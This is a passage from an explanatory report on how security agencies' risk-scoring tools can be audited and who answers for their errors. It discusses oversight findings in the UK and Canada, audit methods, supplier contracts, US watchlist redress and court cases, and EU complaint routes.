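In its early progress reports on that law, which took effect in 2018, the committee warned that the services risked processing data unlawfully while their internal rules, including those for automated analysis, were unfinished. In 2020 it found that the services had handled some bulk datasets unlawfully, and a companion report covered airline passenger data. In 2022 it examined tools that automatically search enormous collections of online and commercially supplied personal data, and concluded that the law did not provide a clear enough basis for using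 them on that scale.

These findings concern whether the services may hold and search the data. They matter for scoring because training a model on unlawfully kept records is a problem however accurate the model is. But the committee's public reports do not give false-positive rates. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee saw these rates and left them out as secret, or the services never calculated them.

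### Canada

The most relevant foreign finding comes from Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can obtain almost any information from any federal department except cabinet secrets. It reviewed how the Canada Border Services Agency picks out air passengers before they land. Border staff sometimes read passenger lists and sometimes use "scenarios", which are combinations of indicators that a computer compares with each booking. The scenarios work much like the European criteria for passenger records.

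The reviewers could read the scenarios and the intelligence behind them, which outside researchers could not. They warned of a risk of discrimination because the border agency had not consistently shown why particular indicators pointed to a threat. The agency also had not documented its choices well enough for anyone to verify that all of them followed the law.

The reviewers had full access, but it did not help much where the border agency had kept no records. They recommended that the agency start collecting the data needed to detect discrimination, including demographic data and a baseline group for comparison. A baseline would let the agency check whether its scenarios singled out one group far more often than that group's share of offences would justify.

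The same review agency has since begun to examine how Canada's security services use and govern AI, but it does not seem to have published its findings. It has the legal power to ask for a model's error rates, but getting them will depend on the services having recorded what happened to the people their tools flagged and to at least some of the people the tools did not flag.

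## How can a scoring tool be audited, and who answers for its errors?

An auditor can't reconstruct results that an agency never recorded, so an audit has to start before officials start using a scoring tool and continue for as long as they use it. The audit also has to record who made each choice. Otherwise, when the tool flags the wrong traveller or scores a danger too low, everyone involved can blame someone else.

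Two published methods cover most of what an audit involves. GAO's *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021) lists 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions for auditors to ask about each. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) sets out a method designed for the Alan Turing Institute after interviews with 28 people and a workshop with industry. It centres on a "system card", a single document with the evidence that a tool meets the agency's requirements. The card's six parts are a summary, the tool's purpose and legal basis, its supply chain, its performance and security, ethics, and plans for monitoring and review.

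Both methods let the agency decide what standard a tool must meet. Powell and Oswald offered their method for trial, and no security agency appears to have published a completed card for a scoring tool.

### Before the tool scores anything

The agency first writes down which decision the score informs. An auditor can test a tool meant for "choosing 200 containers a day to open" because that purpose makes clear how many flags the port can use and the consequences of a mistake, while "finding risky cargo" is too vague to test. Passing an audit for one purpose does not clear the tool for another, such as deciding which importers to prosecute. The agency is therefore asked to list on the system card any prohibited uses and the non-algorithmic options it considered.

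A scenario score might be used to decide whether a cyber attack on the water supply needs its own emergency plan. If no plan or budget depends on the score, an auditor can't judge how accurate it needs to be.

Next, the agency records everything that produces the score, including the data and their sources, the model version, the weights or prompt, and the threshold. For a language model, the agency must also record the documents the model received, the settings that control randomness, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. The auditor can check the record by asking someone who did not build the tool to use it to reproduce 50 old scores. Powell and Oswald want one set of people to fill in the card and another to assess it.

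A scenario record should also preserve the evidence as it stood at the time. Otherwise, a later inquiry can't distinguish what officials should have known from what became obvious only afterwards.

### Testing the scores

The auditor then tests the tool on cases that have known answers and that its developers did not use in training. The cases should be more recent than the training data, because officers will use the tool on future cases. The auditor uses the same cases to check calibration.

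Unflagged cases are harder to test. The port in the earlier example leaves 98,000 containers unopened each year. Suppose an auditor opens 300 of them at random and finds no drugs. If 1% of the unopened containers held drugs, the auditor would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, so the auditor can't confidently rule out 980 missed shipments. As a rough rule, finding nothing in *n* random checks shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that fewer than one unopened container in 1,000 holds drugs, the auditor would need to open about 3,000 and find nothing.

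No inspection can show whether a scenario score is correct. The auditor can check the tool against records of past water outages and also test it on warning signs that are more common than the disaster itself. For example, a tool that estimates the chance of a destructive attack on a water company should also be able to predict roughly how many such companies will find intruders in their networks next year.

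The auditor can also add up the probabilities a tool assigned to many risks, which gives the number of events to expect. If the total is six over five years and 15 of the events happen, the tool is probably scoring too low, although no single event proves it. This check works best when the risks are unrelated, because one war could trigger several events at once.

The next test measures errors by group. For travellers, the auditor compares the share of harmless people the tool flags in each group. Large differences can be hard to detect in small samples. If the tool flags 1% of harmless travellers, a sample of 200 from one community would contain about two flags, too few to tell a rate of 1% from one of 2%.

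A tool that scores scenarios rather than individual people might still score attacks consistently lower than floods. The auditor can check for this by comparing the tool's scores with a human panel's, separately for attacks, accidents and natural hazards. The auditor should also ask for separate estimates of harm to groups such as hospital patients, because a national total can hide severe harm to a small group.

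The auditor then removes or changes evidence and runs the tool again, as in the earlier tests for hidden weights. It helps to write down the expected result beforehand, since almost any change in a score can seem reasonable afterwards. Some changes, such as reordering the documents, should not affect the score. If reordering them raises the estimated likelihood of the water attack from 4% to 6%, the attack moves up a band on the British scale for no good reason.

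### Running the tool beside existing practice

A tool that passes these tests is ready for a trial in which it scores live cases while officers keep working without seeing its results. Suppose the tool and the officers each select 200 containers a day, with 120 in common. The port opens all 280, without telling inspectors how each was selected, and compares the 80 that only the tool selected with the 80 that only the officers selected. If inspectors find drugs in 180 of the tool's 2,400 containers over 30 days and in 120 of the officers' 2,400, the tool's selections are better.

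The port has to open 40% more containers during the trial, and it still needs a random sample of the containers that neither the tool nor the officers chose. The agency should set the pass mark before the trial starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to call any result a success.

The equivalent trial for scenarios runs for one full edition of the risk register, with the tool acting as the separate second panel described earlier. Officials can then re-examine every risk on which the tool and the human panel differ by more than one band, although the comparison won't show which is right.

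Once the tool is in use, every case should have a log entry with the input, model version, score, threshold, the officer's decision and the outcome, if known. The log has to include cases that the tool did not flag, or nobody will be able to trace how the tool missed a smuggler. For scenarios, it should also include discarded runs, because an official who wants a bigger budget could run a model three times, get likelihoods of 3%, 6% and 14%, and report only the 14%.

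The agency needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the data, model, prompt or threshold, and also at regular intervals, because smugglers can change their methods while the tool stays the same. Under GAO's framework, agencies should decide in advance how much drift (gradual change in the data or the model) they will accept. Running each new version on the same past cases shows whose results have changed, even if the overall error rate has not.

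The British government reassesses the risks in its national register on a rolling basis, so changing the model partway through would leave a chart that mixes scores from two models. Officials would have to rescore every entry with the new model before they could compare the risks fairly.

### When a company owns the model

An agency that builds its own model can leave it unchanged between reviews, but if it rents one over the internet, the supplier may alter it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% in March to 51% in June. Critics replied that the model's behaviour had changed more than its ability. Either kind of change would matter to a border agency, because a tool it had tested in March would be giving different answers in June under the same name.

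The safest arrangement is to run a fixed copy on the agency's own computers. If the supplier refuses, the agency has to rely on the contract, and a police lawyer told Powell and Oswald that "contract is king". They suggest clauses that:

- allow audits and spot checks, including by an independent third party
- require the supplier to report and fix faults
- preserve time-stamped copies of the system, so that investigators can examine the version that caused harm
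- document where the training data came from
- disclose other customers who might raise security concerns
- limit how the supplier uses the agency's data to improve its product

A supplier worried about trade secrets can place its model in escrow, where a trusted third party holds it and lets auditors examine it. Powell and Oswald also point to standard clauses from the City of Amsterdam that require a supplier, where necessary, to explain why its tool reached a particular decision and to provide information for legal proceedings.

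Powell and Oswald want the agency to update the system card after every supplier update, which it can do only if the supplier announces them. A contract could require 90 days' notice, during which the agency runs the old and new versions on the same cases. It could require similar notice before the supplier withdraws a model, but the agency also needs a fallback that its staff have practised using. A risk register could manage without a model for a few months, but a port that had abandoned its old rules would have problems the same morning.

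A contract is of little use to an agency whose staff can't interpret what the supplier discloses. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a short official summary of the method, acknowledges that the method takes considerable expertise and that suppliers may be reluctant to share information. Agencies may also struggle to hire outside help. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, reports skills shortages among the firms that check AI systems. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* describes limits on both supply and demand for such checks in defence and security.

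### Auditing a secret tool

Auditors with security clearance can follow the same steps for a secret tool and publish a summary. GAO did something similar for the terrorist watchlist, a US database of known and suspected terrorists. The watchlist is not an AI score, because people nominate and approve the names on it, but screening systems check travellers against it.

GAO finished a restricted report in March 2025 and then spent five months working with the agencies on a public version. The public version, *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), leaves out the number of Americans on the list, some of the criteria and four of the 24 recommendations. It does show how many people complained, how often a complaint changed someone's status, and that the agencies had carried out one recommendation by August 2025.

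An audit of a scoring tool could work the same way. Cleared auditors would run their own test cases in the agency's secure offices. They could then publish a summary giving the share of flags that proved right, the share of harmless people stopped in each group, the number of unflagged cases checked and the date of the last model change. None of this would reveal which routes a smuggler should avoid. The agency might try to remove embarrassing details along with dangerous ones, so the auditors should also give the full report to legislators who are allowed to read it.

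Powell and Oswald's interviewees generally did not see independent oversight bodies as an integral part of assurance, though some thought the idea deserved more consideration. Leaving these bodies out seems a mistake when the public can't examine the tools. Powell and Oswald warn that an agency whose own staff assess its tools risks "marking your own homework favourably".

### One traveller's complaint in the United States

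Suppose officers pull an American aside on every trip because a screening system confuses her with a suspect who has a similar name. Nobody at the airport tells her why. She can complain to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP) by filling out an online form, which takes about half an hour, and sending a copy of her passport. DHS expects about 26,000 such requests a year and assigns ten full-time employees to them. That is about 48 minutes of staff time per request, although other agencies do some of the checking.

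If a traveler's complaint concerns the watchlist, the FBI's Threat Screening Center reviews the record. Once the Center establishes that she is not the suspect, Customs and Border Protection can create an override so that its officers stop referring her for extra checks. The Transportation Security Administration can add her to its Cleared List, and she can enter a seven-digit number when she books flights. The Department of Homeland Security may send her a letter stating that it has made any necessary changes, but it normally won't confirm or deny that she was linked to the watchlist.

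US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent TRIP about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned the watchlist, and GAO reports their outcomes.

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| No change | 171 (59%) |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 (31%) |
| Mistaken for someone on the watchlist | 21 (7%) |
| Moved to a less restrictive category | 9 (3%) |

About two in five of these complaints therefore exposed a mistaken match or changed the person's status. That share can't be taken as the error rate for the whole watchlist, because people with good reason to complain are probably more likely to do so. Some of those removed may also have met the criteria when officials first listed them. There is no separate count of complaints from people whom a risk score flagged without a watchlist match.

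An override helps this traveller but leaves the faulty matching rule in place for the next person with a similar name. TRIP's corrections record confirmed errors, so an auditor should check whether the people who maintain the screening system receive them. GAO also recommended that the agencies set overall time limits for handling watchlist complaints.

### What a court may see

People on the No Fly List, a part of the watchlist that bars them from boarding, can learn more. Before 2015, TRIP's letters did not confirm or deny that a traveller was on the list. A court found this unconstitutional, according to a ruling on the legal website FindLaw. A citizen or permanent resident can now learn that she is on the list, request an unclassified summary of the reasons and reply to it. The head of the TSA then makes the final decision. Nine people requested more information in the period GAO studied.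 One moved to a less restrictive category, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended.

A summary can give very little detail. In *Fahmi Moharam v. TSA* (2025), a man on the No Fly List objected that he couldn't answer a summary that did not specify which of his "activities" had caused concern. He asked the TSA to show the classified evidence to lawyers with security clearance, and it refused.

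Judges can review secret evidence that the traveller cannot see. In *Saad bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (Pillard, 2026), a federal appeals court ruled on the case of an American who could not board a flight home in 2019. The summary he was given cited an association with a terrorist organisation and doubts about his candour in a 2012 FBI interview, soon after a flight he took at 16 or 17. He denied the association and said he had answered truthfully. The judges read the secret evidence without him or his lawyer and upheld the TSA's decision in April 2026. They called their role in reviewing the facts "highly deferential", and in this type of case they had no power to review the Threat Screening Center, whose recommendation the TSA had followed. In a companion case, the same court (D.C. Circuit, 2026) explained that his challenge to the wider watchlist belonged in a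 lower court.

Travellers who face only extra searches learn even less. FindLaw's *Halil Demir v. Markwayne Mullin* reproduces a 2026 ruling about the head of an American charity who filed five complaints between 2016 and 2022. DHS sent him a brief standard letter that did not confirm or deny that he was on a list. The appeals court let him challenge his suspected listing in a trial court, but he would have to start again in an appeals court to challenge TRIP itself. Extra screening is a common result of a high risk score, so many wrongly scored travellers are probably closer to his position than to Khalid's.

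These cases show why agencies need to keep logs long enough for a judge to examine the scores. The EU's AI Act requires a border force to keep its logs for at least six months, but Khalid waited about three years for the TSA's final decision and almost four more for the court's.

### A complaint in Europe

A passenger wrongly flagged by the EU's passenger-record scheme can write to the data protection officer at the national Passenger Information Unit. She can ask to see, correct or delete her data, and can claim compensation if the authorities processed it unlawfully. TRIP corrects records too, but does not pay compensation. If a review finds that a match was false, the national unit may keep a note of this for as long as it holds the underlying passenger data, to avoid repeating the mistake.

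The authorities can restrict a person's access to their file on security grounds. The person can then ask the national data protection authority to check the file. It must at least tell them that it has made the necessary checks and that they can go to court. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a Belgian who had been refused a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations. A police oversight body told him only that it had made the checks. The Court held that people must be able to challenge such an answer before a judge.

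Under the European process, an independent body can check the passenger's case before she has to sue, although its letter to her may contain no more information than one from TRIP. There seem to be no EU-wide figures on how many passengers complain about automated flags or obtain corrections. Many never learn that they were flagged.

British courts have another partial solution for some cases that involve secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the evidence and argues on the person's behalf, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. The advocate could at least ask how often a tool had been wrong about similar travellers.

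### Who answers for a wrong flag?

Several people usually contribute to a wrong flag, and each has a plausible way to blame someone else.

| Who | What they should answer for | How they can pass the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Known flaws, misleading test results, unannounced changes | The agency used the tool for something the developer had not tested |
| Buying agency | Choice of tool, testing, threshold, contract | The supplier would not let the agency examine the model |
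| Analyst | Rules, prompts and data that the analyst supplied | Managers had approved the tool |
| Deciding official | Mistakes visible in the file | The official followed a specialist recommendation |
| Minister | Legal powers, staffing, how many wrong stops are acceptable | It was an operational matter |

Khalid's case shows how responsibility can rest with an agency that a court cannot review, even when no one acts improperly. Other agencies nominate people for the watchlist, and the Threat Screening Center decides whom to include. In his case, the TSA closely followed the Center's recommendation. The court found it reasonable for the TSA to trust the Center's analysis, but could not review the Center itself.

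The agency that bought the tool should be the first to answer to the traveller for the tool's errors. She has no contract with the developer and may not know its name. The agency chose the tool and can claim against the supplier if the contract allows it. It can't fairly use the supplier's secrecy as an excuse, because it accepted that secrecy when it bought the tool.

Some wrong flags are nobody's fault. If a minister accepts a threshold that flags 1% of harmless travellers, the tool will flag thousands of them even if every employee does the job perfectly. Those travellers still need their flags corrected quickly. The minister should have to justify that error rate, and officers should answer only for errors that they had the time and information to catch.

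The person closest to the error often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with 72 seconds per flag could easily be blamed for the tool's errors in this way.

Managers can prevent some of this by signing off on specific decisions. One named person could approve the threshold, another the test results and another each model update. Powell and Oswald reported concern that review boards may be reluctant to take final responsibility for a system that no single person fully understands. They want senior managers to oversee bought-in AI as part of their ordinary responsibility for risk. In its audit of the cybersecurity tool, GAO found that DHS had not clearly defined who was responsible for it. DHS wrote the roles down in January 2025 and assigned one office to review privacy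 twice a year.

### Who answers for a scenario scored too low?

Suppose a model and a panel both rate the water attack as "moderate", the government buys few water tankers, and an attack then leaves a city without mains water for a month. The attack doesn't prove that the likelihood estimate was too low, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. The consequence score is easier to criticise if the damage far exceeded what was supposed to be a reasonable worst case.

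An investigator would need to know what evidence officials had, whether anyone had argued for a higher score, and whether a higher score would have led the government to buy more tankers. If the minister had already refused to pay for more, correcting the score might have changed nothing.

The developer has the easiest defence, because it can argue that its model's output reflected the question and evidence supplied, but it should still answer for hiding a known tendency to underestimate disasters. The department that owns the risk should answer for the scenario, the evidence and the final figure, even if the figure came from a model. An analyst who wrote a misleading prompt should answer for it, but the central team that chose the model and the aggregation rule should answer for errors throughout the register. The official who turned the score into a plan answers for that decision, and the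 minister answers for how much protection the government bought.

The department can reply that a register is not a prediction, the official can say that the experts had agreed, and the minister can say that nobody had warned of anything worse than "moderate". A short signed note for each major risk would make these replies easier to test. The note would record the score, the strongest dissent, the plan or spending that followed, and the reasons for doing no more.

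An individual victim cannot get a scenario score corrected through a complaint, so accountability usually depends on parliament, auditors or a public inquiry. These can be slow: the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on preparedness in July 2024, more than four years after the pandemic began and two weeks after the governing party lost power.

Punishing individual forecasters creates a different problem by encouraging them to overstate risk. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over their assessment of risk before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014 but upheld part of the case against the official, who had publicly reassured residents. If analysts can go to prison for a score that is too low but face no penalty for one that is too high, they will push every score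 up, and ministers will no longer be able to tell which risks are serious.
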